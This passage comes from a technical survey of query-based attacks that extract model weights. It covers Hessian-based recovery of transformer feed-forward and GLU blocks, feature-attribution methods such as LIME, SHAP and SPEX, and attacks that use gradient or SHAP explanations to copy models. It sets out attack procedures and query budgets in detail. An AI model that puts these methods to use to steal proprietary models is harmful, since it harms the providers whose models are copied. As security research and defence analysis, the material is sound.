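In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) tested this method at NIST on small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They trained three models with GELU and three with SiLU on CIFAR-10, and all six reached test accuracies of 78% to 80%. Each model had four blocks, and each block's feed-forward network had 64 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 64 outputs.

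The second derivative with respect to one feature comes from three nearby queries:

(g(x + h·eᵢ) − 2g(x) + g(x − h·eᵢ)) / h²

One of these queries, the one at x, is the same for every feature. Each pair of different features takes four more, so d features take 1 + 2d + 4·d(d − 1)/2 = 2d² + 1 queries in total, or 8,193 when d = 64. Each answer contains 64 outputs, so the same queries yield 64 Hessians, one per output. The attack forms 16 randomly weighted combinations of these Hessians and factorises them together.

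Hasan and Vassilev measured success by the cosine of the angle between each recovered direction and the true one, ignoring the sign. A cosine of 1 is a perfect match, and 0.90 is an angle of about 26 degrees. The average cosine was 0.919 for GELU, with 87% of directions above 0.90, and 0.940 for SiLU, with 91% above 0.90. With only four mixtures, the average was about 0.53. Four mixtures give 8,320 equations for 8,576 unknowns, so a wrong set of directions can reproduce the measurements almost perfectly.

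This is far less precise than the ReLU attacks, which recovered some weights to nine decimal places. When Hasan and Vassilev gave the attack exact Hessians for one GELU model, the average rose only from 0.920 to 0.934, so most of the remaining error came from the factorisation, not the measurements.

They then kept the recovered directions fixed and fitted everything else in the block (the signs and lengths of the weight vectors, the biases and the second layer) to another 12,000 answers. With this copy in place of the original block, the classifier agreed with the original classifier on 92.8% of test images for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU, and its accuracy fell by 1.24 and 0.57 percentage points respectively. All the other weights in the classifier were the original ones, so these figures do not show how well a fully copied model would perform. Hasan and Vassilev also did not compare their copy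 with one trained on the same answers without fixing the directions, so it is unclear how much the recovered directions contributed.

The attack needs unusual access. The attacker must be able to choose the 64 numbers that enter the feed-forward network, after the normalisation step, and see the 64 numbers that come out. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that this could happen where a service lets customers call parts of a model separately, or in split inference, where different machines run different parts. The final fit also requires inputs that the earlier layers would pass to the block when processing real images. An ordinary chat interface offers none of this access, because its users only send and receive text.

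### Rounding and noise

Second derivatives are even more sensitive to rounding than slopes, because the attacker divides by h², the square of the step size, instead of h. If the service rounds its answers to four decimals, each answer can be off by 0.00005. The second derivative for one feature combines three answers with weights 1, −2 and 1, so it can be off by up to 0.0002/h². With Hasan and Vassilev's usual step of 0.01, the error can be as large as 2.

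In their test on a GELU model, such rounding reduced the average cosine from about 0.92 to 0.33, and no direction had a cosine above 0.90. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 had almost the same effect. But the attacker can take larger steps. A step of 0.30 reduces the possible rounding error to about 0.002, but it also measures the curvature over a wider interval. With this step, the average cosine rose back to 0.919 under rounding and 0.908 under noise.

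The attacker can find the best step without knowing the true weights, because it is the one at which the recovered directions most closely reproduce the measured Hessians. Each step tried takes another 8,193 queries. A defence that looks effective against a fixed step can therefore fail against an attacker who adjusts the step. Hasan and Vassilev tested only one level of rounding and one of noise, so stronger versions of these defences might still work.

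### Gated blocks in language models

Many current language models use a different feed-forward network, called a gated linear unit (GLU). Each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. One set produces a gate value a, the other produces a value u, and the unit outputs SiLU(a)·u. The Hessian of this output mixes the two sets of weights, so the factorisation above does not apply directly.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, separate them by querying both x and −x. They still use Hessians to find the directions of the gate weights. In a block without biases, reversing the sign of the input reverses the signs of both a and u. Suppose a = 2 and u = 3 at x. The unit's output is about 5.28 at x and 0.72 at −x. Their average is 3, which is always a·u/2. Half their difference is about 2.28, which would be the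 same if a were −2. Half the difference therefore helps determine the size of the weights before the gate's sign is known, and the average then determines that sign.

Shi and Fu applied the method to single blocks from published models, with the following results when the blocks ran in 64-bit arithmetic:

- In six blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, they recovered the weights for all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the 1,024 outputs. The typical error in the output was between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶ of its size.
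- In a block of Llama-3.2-1B, they found all 8,192 gate directions, but only for 256 of the 2,048 inputs.
- In a block of Gemma-3-1B, which uses GELU in its gates, they covered every input and output with a typical error of 0.5%.

The results were worse in BF16, the 16-bit format that deployed models use, which has two to three significant digits. For a Qwen block running in BF16, the typical error was 4.6%, and only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched the stored ones exactly. Most of the recovered gate directions were nearly perfect, but at least one was almost perpendicular to the true direction.

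The attacks took between 9.9 and 28.5 million queries to the block. Shi and Fu estimate that this would take 27 hours to 33 days at 10 to 100 milliseconds per query. They say that a text interface does not let users query a block directly, and that nobody has shown how to work out a block's outputs from those of the whole model.

### A complete transformer block

Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered attention and the feed-forward network together in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026). Most earlier attacks on attention left out normalisation, even when they included a feed-forward network. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) covers an attention layer with a single head (one pattern for mixing tokens) in a somewhat simplified setting. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) covers several heads.

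In a complete transformer block, the attacker can't observe attention and the feed-forward network separately. The block normalises the tokens, applies attention and adds the result to the last token. It then normalises this sum, applies the feed-forward network and adds its output to the sum. Zheng and colleagues separate the two parts with two special kinds of input.

The first ends with a token whose numbers are all zero. Attention weights each token by comparing it with the last one, and comparing any token with a zero token gives zero. All tokens therefore receive equal weight, and attention reduces to averaging the tokens and multiplying the result by a fixed matrix M. The attacker puts a varying number of copies of another token before the zero token. Attention's output grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the feed-forward network's output barely changes because normalisation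 keeps its input at almost the same length, so the attacker can recover M from the part of the answer that grows.

The other kind of input has only one token, which therefore receives all the attention weight. The attacker can use M to calculate what attention does to this token, and thus what enters the feed-forward network. Subtracting the known sum from the block's output leaves the feed-forward network's output. With many such pairs of inputs and outputs, the attacker can recover the feed-forward network, then work out the individual heads and adjust all the weights together.

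For blocks with ReLU, the attack fits a feed-forward network twice as wide as the real one to the pairs, merges neurons that switch at the same place, and keeps those that matter most. Because it avoids small steps, it is much less sensitive to rounding than finite differences. On the largest blocks, with 0.8 to 1.0 million parameters, the error on new inputs was at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.8% in BF16. The attack needed fewer than half a million queries. Zheng and colleagues tested it on artificial blocks, not on parts of a published model.

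| Work | What the attacker queried | Arithmetic | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Vassilev | Feed-forward network, 64 inputs, 128 neurons | – | 20,193 | 93% to 95% agreement after replacing one block |
| Shi and Fu | Three Qwen feed-forward blocks, 128 of 1,024 outputs | 64-bit | 28.5 million each | Typical error below 10⁻⁶ |
| Shi and Fu | Qwen feed-forward block, 192 of 1,024 inputs | BF16 | 9.9 million | Typical error 4.6% |
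| Zheng and colleagues | Complete artificial block, up to 1.0 million parameters | BF16 | Under 0.5 million | Error at most 0.8% |

### Obstacles to extracting a whole transformer

All these attacks require inputs that a user of a language model cannot send. The model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the first block can receive only 100,000 different lists, ignoring any information the model adds about position. These lists are very unlikely to include a pair that differs by a tiny step in one number, a pair x and −x, or a list of zeros. The user has even less control over the inputs to later blocks, because they come from the blocks before them.

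A block's output is equally hard to reach, because every later block changes it before the user sees anything. The attack on the output layer can reveal the final hidden state up to an unknown matrix, but that state is the combined result of all the blocks.

Attention and normalisation are smaller obstacles now than at the start of 2026, at least for a single block. But the method of Zheng and colleagues assumes that the block has no positional encoding, the information about word order that language models usually add. Normalisation also adds its own curvature to the output. Hasan and Vassilev avoided this by querying after the normalisation step, and they note that an attacker who can only query before it would have to separate this curvature from that of the activation function.

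Attacking larger networks takes more computation as well as more queries. For a feed-forward network with 4,096 inputs, the formula 2d² + 1 gives about 34 million queries, which would take about four days at 100 queries a second. Storing the measurements is harder. Shi and Fu estimate that the full set of Hessians for one Qwen block would take 256 gigabytes, and they extended the attack on these blocks by at most 192 inputs at a time.

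Limited precision also makes deeper models harder to recover. An error of 0.8% may be acceptable in one block, but an attacker who recovers the blocks in order would carry it into the next, and rounding errors already stop the ReLU attacks in much smaller networks. Zheng and colleagues describe a November 2026 attack by Lin and co-authors that does recover several transformer layers if the attacker already knows the positional encodings. It worked on small artificial models computing in 128-bit arithmetic, and the attacker saw the final hidden state of every token.

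## Measuring which input features drive an output

Nobody has recovered the inner weights of a large language model through its text interface, but anyone who can query the model can measure which words of a prompt drive its answer. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its effect on one particular output. The methods below all change the input and compare the outputs, so they work on any kind of model. The comparison requires a number, such as the logit of a class. For text answers, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the model assigns to its original answer after the prompt changes.

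### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest method replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value, called the baseline, and records how far the output falls. The baseline may be zero in a table of numbers, a blurred patch in an image, or a mask token in text. With d features, this takes d + 1 queries, one for the original input and one for each feature.

Consider a model with three features:

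f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + 2·x₁·x₂

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 3. With a baseline of zero, removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, removing x₂ lowers it by 2, and removing x₃ changes nothing. These scores add up to 5, more than the whole output, because removing either x₁ or x₂ eliminates the term 2·x₁·x₂, so it counts twice. The method can also give a score of zero to features that matter. If a model returns the larger of two features and they are equal, removing either one alone has no effect, so both score zero.

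Finite differences also take d + 1 queries. At (1, 1, 1) the slopes of f are 3, 2 and 0, the same as the masking scores, because f is linear in each feature taken separately. For other functions the two methods can give very different scores, because a slope measures only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose a model returns the sigmoid of 10·x₁. At x₁ = 1 the probability is 0.99995 and the slope is only about 0.0005, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the probability to 0.5.

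### Fitting a linear model to random masks

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many random combinations of features and queries the model on each masked version. It then fits a linear model

g(m) = a₀ + a₁m₁ + … + a_d·m_d

where mᵢ is 1 if feature i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit minimizes the squared differences between g and the model's answers, giving more weight to versions close to the original input. LIME uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero. The coefficients a₁ to a_d are the attributions.

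The choice of weights can change the scores. If all eight masked versions of the example have equal weight, the fit gives 2, 1 and 0 (ignoring the shrinkage from LASSO). If nearly all the weight goes to the original and the three versions with one hidden feature, the fit gives 3, 2 and 0, the same scores as masking one feature at a time. The user also chooses the number of queries, and with few queries the scores depend heavily on which masks happened to be drawn.

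### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S keep their values and all others take the baseline. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where S runs over all sets that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The difference in the last bracket is what feature i adds to the features already present. The weights make φᵢ the average of this addition over every order in which the features could arrive.

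The example needs eight queries:

| Visible features | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it has one feature and 1/3 when it has two. The scores are therefore

φ₁ = 1/3·1 + 1/6·3 + 1/6·1 + 1/3·3 = 2

φ₂ = 1/3·0 + 1/6·2 + 1/6·0 + 1/3·2 = 1

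and φ₃ = 0, because x₃ never adds anything. The scores now add up to 3, the difference between the output and the baseline output. Feature x₁ gets all of its own term and half of the shared one.

The Shapley value is the only way of scoring features that has all four properties listed in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026). The scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, features without effect get zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each function.

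If nothing is known about the model, computing the scores exactly requires querying all 2^d sets, because each output has a nonzero weight in the formula and a single missing one leaves the scores undetermined. That means about a million queries for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Faster exact methods exist for some kinds of model, such as decision trees, but they require knowledge of the model's structure.

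### KernelSHAP and sampling

SHAP is a family of attribution methods based on Shapley values, and KernelSHAP is its query-only version. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to masked versions of the input. The difference is in the weights. A version with ℓ visible features gets the weight

w(ℓ) = 1 / [ ℓ · (d − ℓ) · C(d, ℓ) ]

where C(d, ℓ) is the number of sets of that size. The fit must also match the model exactly when all features are visible and when none are. With these weights, a fit to all 2^d versions gives the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP queries only a random sample of versions and accepts an estimate. Versions with very few or very many visible features matter most. With ten features, a version showing one or nine has 70 times the weight of a version showing five.

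Practitioners often query each set together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that this helps because pairing removes from the fit any part of the output that is the same for a set and its complement, and that part has no effect on the Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that KernelSHAP with paired samples gives the same estimates as a fit that includes every interaction between two features.

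For a model without interactions among three or more features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to an empty input and what it adds to an input that has all the other features. In the example, x₁ adds 1 and 3, which average to 2. Computing the Shapley values for such a model takes only 2d queries.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators at about 100 queries per feature. On health survey data with 79 features, they used 5,864 queries instead of 2⁷⁹. The mean squared error was 0.0035 for averaging over random feature orders and 0.0006 for an improved KernelSHAP. Their own estimator, OddSHAP, reduced it to 0.00006 by adding selected larger interactions to the fit. OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks, though other estimators were more accurate on some smaller tasks.

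### Finding the few interactions that matter

Scoring each word separately can misrepresent how words affect a model's output. Kang and colleagues found that, in "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" individually, although only the combination is positive. Scoring every combination is impossible for long texts, but most combinations have little effect on the output.

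Their method, SPEX, writes the output as a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each set T of features. A coefficient counts as positive if an even number of the features in T are visible and negative if an odd number are. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, and SPEX looks for the few large ones:

1. It chooses masks so that the answers reveal the totals of 256 groups of coefficients. A group with only one large coefficient has a total close to that coefficient.
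2. It repeats the masks with certain features switched between visible and hidden. The sign of a group's total flips if T contains an odd number of those features.
3. The pattern of flips identifies T. SPEX chooses the switches according to an error-correcting code, so it can tolerate some wrong signs.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from two other random groupings, which may leave further large coefficients alone in their groups.

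For 93 to 215 features, this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries. The number grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

Kang and colleagues tested how well each explanation predicted the model's answers when each text was masked in 10,000 new random ways. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The table shows results for movie reviews and for two sets of questions about longer texts, HotpotQA and DROP.

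| Text | Queries (thousands) | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16–22 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 28–31 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 43 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

The negative scores mean that SHAP predicted worse than a constant guess, partly because Shapley values are meant to divide one output among the input features, not to predict other outputs. Anyone who uses them to predict what the model would do without certain words will often be wrong.

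SPEX also works on closed models. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model gave the wrong true-or-false answer 92.1% of the time. Using only the log-probabilities of "True" and "False", they found that the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever" made the wrong answer more likely, perhaps because the model had learned the original puzzle too well. For models that no longer return log-probabilities, an outsider would have to ask each masked version of the question many times and count the answers.

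### Fewer queries with a proxy model

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that when a set of features interacts strongly, smaller sets within it usually interact strongly as well. For example, if three words interact strongly, pairs of those words usually do too. In two tasks, they removed one feature at a time from each of the strongest interactions. On average, over 80% of the resulting sets were also among the strongest. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, learn such patterns well from little data.

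ProxySPEX queries the model on inputs with random sets of features masked, trains boosted trees to predict the model's outputs, and calculates the feature interactions from the trees without further queries. Butler and colleagues used between 2·n·log₂(n) and 8·n·log₂(n) masks for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. On sentiment and image-caption tasks, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Across four datasets, its explanations were about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear fit. It did poorly on artificial functions in which large groups of features interacted but smaller groups of the same features did not.

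The trees only approximate the model, so even unlimited queries may not give the exact scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ProxySHAP, which estimates the part of the output that the trees miss and adds its effect to the scores. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an interaction version of KernelSHAP, with both small and large query budgets.

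Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features, because with more features its random error can exceed the error it removes. They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 1,000 to 100,000 queries to explain inputs of about 60 to 72 features. In these tests, the correction took about ten times as long to compute and did not improve the result.

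All these savings depend on most interactions being negligible. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) supports this assumption by showing that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a language model's outputs on all masked versions of its inputs. Testing every masked version is possible only for inputs with few features, so the result is weaker evidence for long documents.

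### Where attributions mislead

An attribution always compares the input with a baseline, so a different baseline can change the scores. In the example, the scores at (1, 1, 1) are 2, 1 and 0 with a baseline of zero. If the baseline for x₂ is 1 instead, hiding x₂ changes nothing, and the scores become 3, 0 and 0. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure changes from different baselines. Replacing hidden features with values from other inputs and averaging the outputs makes the result depend less on a single baseline, but with 100 such inputs, each mask takes 100 queries.

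Correlated features cause a related problem. Suppose a lender records income in both dollars and euros, scaled so that the two features are always equal. A model that uses only dollars and one that uses only euros give every real applicant the same answer, but their attributions are opposite. Masking one income can distinguish the models because it creates an unrealistic applicant whose two incomes disagree. Filling in the masked income to match the other keeps the applicant realistic, but both features then get equal credit, even though each model ignores one of them. An outsider may also lack the data needed to fill in realistic values.

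Masked texts are just as artificial. Butler and colleagues illustrate masking with "The sequel truly elevated the original", in which mask tokens replace the third and fourth words. A model may react to the gap itself as well as to the missing words. The R² scores above have the same limitation because they measure how well an explanation predicts answers to damaged texts, not to natural rewordings. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) adds that in neural networks the result can depend on which features change together.

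Random masks make the scores vary from run to run, and halving the typical sampling error takes about four times as many queries. Interactions are even harder to estimate. Thies and colleagues give a limit on the variance of the correction that ProxySHAP uses, and this limit grows in proportion to n^(k−1) for interactions among k of n features. With 100 features, three-way interactions may therefore need 100 times as many queries as pairs. Error also depends on the estimator. On crime data with 101 features, Fumagalli and colleagues measured mean squared errors from 0.13 to 190 across estimators with the same 11,126 queries.

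### From influence to weights

In a linear model, masking and Shapley values both give feature i the score wᵢ·(xᵢ − bᵢ), where bᵢ is the feature's baseline. Dividing this score by the known difference xᵢ − bᵢ gives the weight wᵢ, which finite differences also recover.

In other models, a feature's score applies only to the input it was computed for. The Shapley value of x₁ is 2 at (1, 1, 1), 1 at (1, 0, 1) and 8 at (2, 3, 1), even though the function is the same. A single attribution also contains far too few numbers to determine a network. For the 784-128-1 network from the earlier sections, an attribution has 784 scores, while the network has 100,480 parameters.

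### Attributions computed by the attacker

These methods need only queries, so a provider cannot prevent them by declining to offer explanations. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, calls explanations "attacker-derived" when the attacker computes them from the target's answers or from a substitute model.

XaMEA, an attack on image classifiers by Yan and co-authors, trains a copy to match both the target's predictions and maps showing which parts of the image mattered. The maps improved the copies most on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Oksuz and colleagues report that part of this improvement remained when the target returned no maps and the attacker had to derive them.

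Other attacks use derived explanations to learn about data rather than to copy the model. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), the attacker trains a substitute model on their own data and computes explanations from it. The attacker then trains a second model to predict these explanations from the target's predictions alone, and uses the predicted explanations to help reconstruct the target's input images. Oksuz and colleagues describe a label-only attack that uses derived importance scores to decide which variants of a record to query. With at most 500 queries, it can identify some records that were in the training data.

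An explanation computed from a model's answers cannot contain more information about the model than those answers do. Any gain must come from using the answers better, from extra queries or from the attacker's own data. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks with and without explanations at the same number of queries. They also warn that one request to an explanation interface may make the provider evaluate the model many times. An attacker who computes the explanations has to make those queries directly. At 5,000 queries per explanation, explaining 1,000 inputs takes five million queries, and the attacker could have trained a copy directly on all of those answers.

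## What gradient and importance explanations reveal about the weights

Outsiders who compute attributions themselves use up queries and get only estimates, but many providers supply explanations directly. According to *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023), the machine-learning services of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google use LIME and SHAP. How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on its type, since a raw gradient can be almost the same as the weights, while a ranking of features may add nothing to an attack.

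### One gradient of a linear model

The gradient of a linear model f(x) = w·x + b with respect to its input is w at every x. A single query that returns both the output and the gradient therefore reveals the whole model, because b = f(x) − w·x. With outputs alone, an attacker needs d + 1 queries, where d is the input dimension.

In logistic regression, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p)·w, so the attacker divides it by p(1 − p) to get the weights w. For example, if p is 0.881, then p(1 − p) is about 0.105, and a gradient of (0.210, −0.0525) means the weights are 2 and −0.5.

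A returned gradient is also more precise than one estimated from outputs. If an interface rounds both outputs and gradients to three decimals, a finite difference with a step of 0.01 can be off by 0.1, while the returned gradient is off by at most 0.0005.

### Differences between gradients in a hidden layer

In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, the gradient is the sum of v·w over the active neurons, where w is a neuron's incoming weights and v its outgoing weight. The two-neuron network from the earlier sections has gradient (0, 0) at (−3, 0), (2, −4) at (0.5, 0) and (−1, −7) at (4, 0). Subtracting each gradient from the next gives (2, −4) and (−3, −3), the scaled weights of P and Q. This takes three queries, while finite differences would take nine. For a network with 784 inputs, measuring the jump at a critical point takes two queries instead of 1,570.

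Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, find points in neighbouring regions by binary search along a random line. They keep halving an interval whose ends have different gradients until it is so short that it almost certainly contains only one neuron's boundary. The difference between the gradients at its ends is then v·w or −v·w for that neuron. They continue along the line until they have found all h neurons.

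They find the signs by querying the outputs at h points x in one linear region and at the mirror image −x of each. Their networks have no biases, so a neuron that is active at x is inactive at −x. The 2h outputs give enough linear equations to determine every sign.

Milli and colleagues prove that this method recovers a functionally equivalent network with probability 1 − δ, using on the order of h·log(h/δ) queries. The query count does not depend on the number of inputs d, and it is close to the minimum because the network has h(d + 1) parameters and each query returns only d + 1 numbers. An attacker who sees only outputs needs at least on the order of d·h queries. Oksuz and colleagues (2026) call these output-only queries "label queries", but in the theorem each one returns the numerical output, which reveals much more than a class label.

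The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The network has a single hidden layer.
- It has no biases.
- The neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, so there can be no more neurons than inputs.

Biases do not affect the search, as the example with P and Q shows, but they rule out the mirror-image method for finding the signs. Milli and colleagues left open whether a similar result holds for deeper networks. In those networks, the difference between two gradients mixes the weights of several layers, so an attacker would still have to remove one layer at a time.

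### Shapley scores of a linear model

With a single baseline, a feature's Shapley score in a linear model is its weight times its difference from the baseline. SHAP usually fills in hidden features from a background dataset and averages the outputs. In a linear model, this has the same effect as setting each hidden feature to its average μᵢ in that dataset, so the average takes the place of the baseline:

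φᵢ = wᵢ·(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Suppose the weights are 2, −0.5 and 4, the averages are 1, 2 and 0.5, and the input is (3, 4, 1). The scores are 4, −1 and 2. An attacker who knows the averages can divide the scores by the input's differences from them (2, 2 and 0.5) and recover the weights from a single explanation.

An attacker who does not know the averages needs two explanations, for inputs x and x′ that differ in every feature. The averages cancel when the attacker subtracts the scores:

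φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′) = wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Once the weights are known, the scores also reveal the averages of the provider's background data.

This works only if the scores are exact and explain the linear output, which for logistic regression is the logit, not the probability. Unless the features are independent, the interface must also fill in hidden features without regard to the visible ones. If it instead chooses values that fit the visible features, correlated features share credit, as with the two income features in the previous section, and the division gives wrong weights.

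### Fitting a copy to gradients

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the target's outputs and its gradients. The copy minimises

‖∇f(x) − ∇f̂(x)‖² + λ·(prediction loss)

where f is the target, f̂ is the copy and λ sets the balance between the two aims. They compared this with training on the outputs alone. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000.

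The advantage was smaller for bigger models. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image classifiers, gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

These figures measure the copies' accuracy on test images, so they show that the copies imitate the original model, not that its weights were recovered. Queries that return gradients also provide far more data. Ten gradients of an MNIST image contain at least 7,840 numbers, as many as 784 lists of ten class scores, so much of the hundredfold reduction in queries comes from getting more numbers per query. The reduction still helps an attacker if the provider charges per query or limits the number of queries.

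Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no real images and sent random noise. On MNIST, the copy of the convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, but only 71% after 10,000 without them. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 50% with gradients and 11% without, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Extraction without any images

MEGEX, an attack by Miura and co-authors, uses gradients to create better inputs than random noise. It trains two networks at once. A generator produces images on which the copy and the target disagree, and the copy learns to give the target's answers on them. To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement ℓ changes with the image x:

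∇ₓℓ = (∂ℓ/∂f̂)·∇f̂(x) + (∂ℓ/∂f)·∇f(x)

The attacker can calculate everything here except ∇f(x), the target's gradient. An earlier attack, DFME (data-free model extraction), estimates this gradient from additional queries, while MEGEX takes it from the explanation.

Oksuz and colleagues (2026) report that DFME copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries, while MEGEX reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million and 91.61% after 20 million. However, the DFME figure comes from a rerun by the MEGEX researchers. An earlier version of their paper, *MEGEX* (2021), notes that DFME's developers had reported 88.1%, which would reduce MEGEX's advantage at 20 million queries from about 10.5 percentage points to 3.5.

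Real services usually process gradients before showing them, to make them easier to read. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradients at several noisy copies of the input. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between smoothed and raw gradients. For MEGEX, the results were mixed. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a follow-up also called *MEGEX*, tested it on three datasets:

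- On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to about 60% when SmoothGrad averaged 25 gradients and to about 40% when it used 10 or only one.
- On Fashion-MNIST, smoothed gradients worked about as well as raw ones.
- On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, every version worked, even one with an untrained generator. This test therefore could not show whether explanations helped.

They concluded that harder tasks require more accurate gradients. Their result may also differ from the earlier one because the attacks use gradients in different ways. Milli and colleagues used them as an additional training target on real images, while MEGEX relies on them to choose its queries.

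Miura and colleagues also tested integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input and multiply it by the difference between the two. Here the baseline was zero. Lengthening the path slightly, from x to (1 + α)x, adds only gradients measured near x. The attacker can therefore recover the gradient at x from two explanations:

(IG((1 + α)x) − IG(x)) / α = x ⊙ ∇f(x)

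where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Dividing by x gives the gradient. Miura and colleagues print the formula without the factor x on the right, which does not follow from their definition.

Their experiment also used too small an α. It approximated the path by 50 points, and an α of 10⁻⁸ almost never moves any of them across a critical point, so the formula returns the average gradient along the path. For example, the slope of f(x) = max(0, x − 1) at x = 3 is 1, but only 34 of the 50 points lie where the function rises, so the attacker would get 0.68 even after dividing by x.

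With integrated gradients, the copy reached only about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attack also did poorly on Fashion-MNIST. Miura and colleagues attribute this to the small linear regions of deep networks, but the formula may also contribute. Oksuz and colleagues (2026), however, cite a 2024 version of the paper and list integrated gradients as useful on Fashion-MNIST.

### Choosing the next query with LIME and SHAP

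AUTOLYCUS uses explanations to decide where to query. It targets simple models of tabular data, such as decision trees and logistic regression. The attacker starts with one to five example inputs per class and sees only the predicted label and an explanation. The attack then repeats four steps:

1. Query an input and find the three features with the highest importance.
2. Create new inputs by changing these features.
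3. Add the new inputs to a queue, with a limit on the number per class.
4. When the query budget runs out, train a copy on all the labelled inputs.

LIME divides each continuous feature into bins and returns the edges of the bin that contains the input, and the attacker moves the feature just past one of these edges. In an example from a crop dataset, this changes humidity from 91.71 to 88.49. SHAP doesn't return bin edges, so the attacker changes the feature by a fixed step.

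The table shows results from Oksuz and colleagues (2023), who took the figures for older attacks from earlier papers instead of rerunning the attacks.

| Target | Explanation | AUTOLYCUS queries | Fidelity | Queries in older attacks, with perfect fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, decision tree | LIME | 10 | 100% | 246 and 361 |
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | SHAP | 100 | 99.2% | Not reported |
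| Adult income, logistic regression | SHAP | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Adult income, decision tree | SHAP | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 and 244,188 |

The last row compares a partial copy with exact ones, so it does not show that the same result can be reached with fewer queries. Oksuz and colleagues (2023) guessed that solving equations would take between 644 and 1,485 queries for the breast cancer model. But the model's dataset has 30 features, so 31 queries would be enough if the interface returned exact probabilities. AUTOLYCUS works without probabilities, so label-only attacks are the fairer comparison.

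The attack failed on images because LIME and SHAP gave individual pixels nearly equal scores, so the attacker could not tell which pixels to change. On a mushroom dataset with 22 features, attacks using SHAP produced copies barely better than those trained without any queries, except when the target was a logistic regression model.

### The same attacker with and without explanations

A comparison with older attacks does not show how much explanations contribute, because the attacks also differ in how they search and what they know. Oksuz and colleagues (2026) define the contribution as the difference between two versions of one attack:

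Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is a measure of success, such as fidelity, and A is the attack. Both versions of the attack receive the predictions o, prior knowledge K and query budget Q, but only the first receives the explanations e. The 2023 tests of AUTOLYCUS did not measure the version without explanations. Their simplest baseline was a copy trained on the initial examples with no queries.

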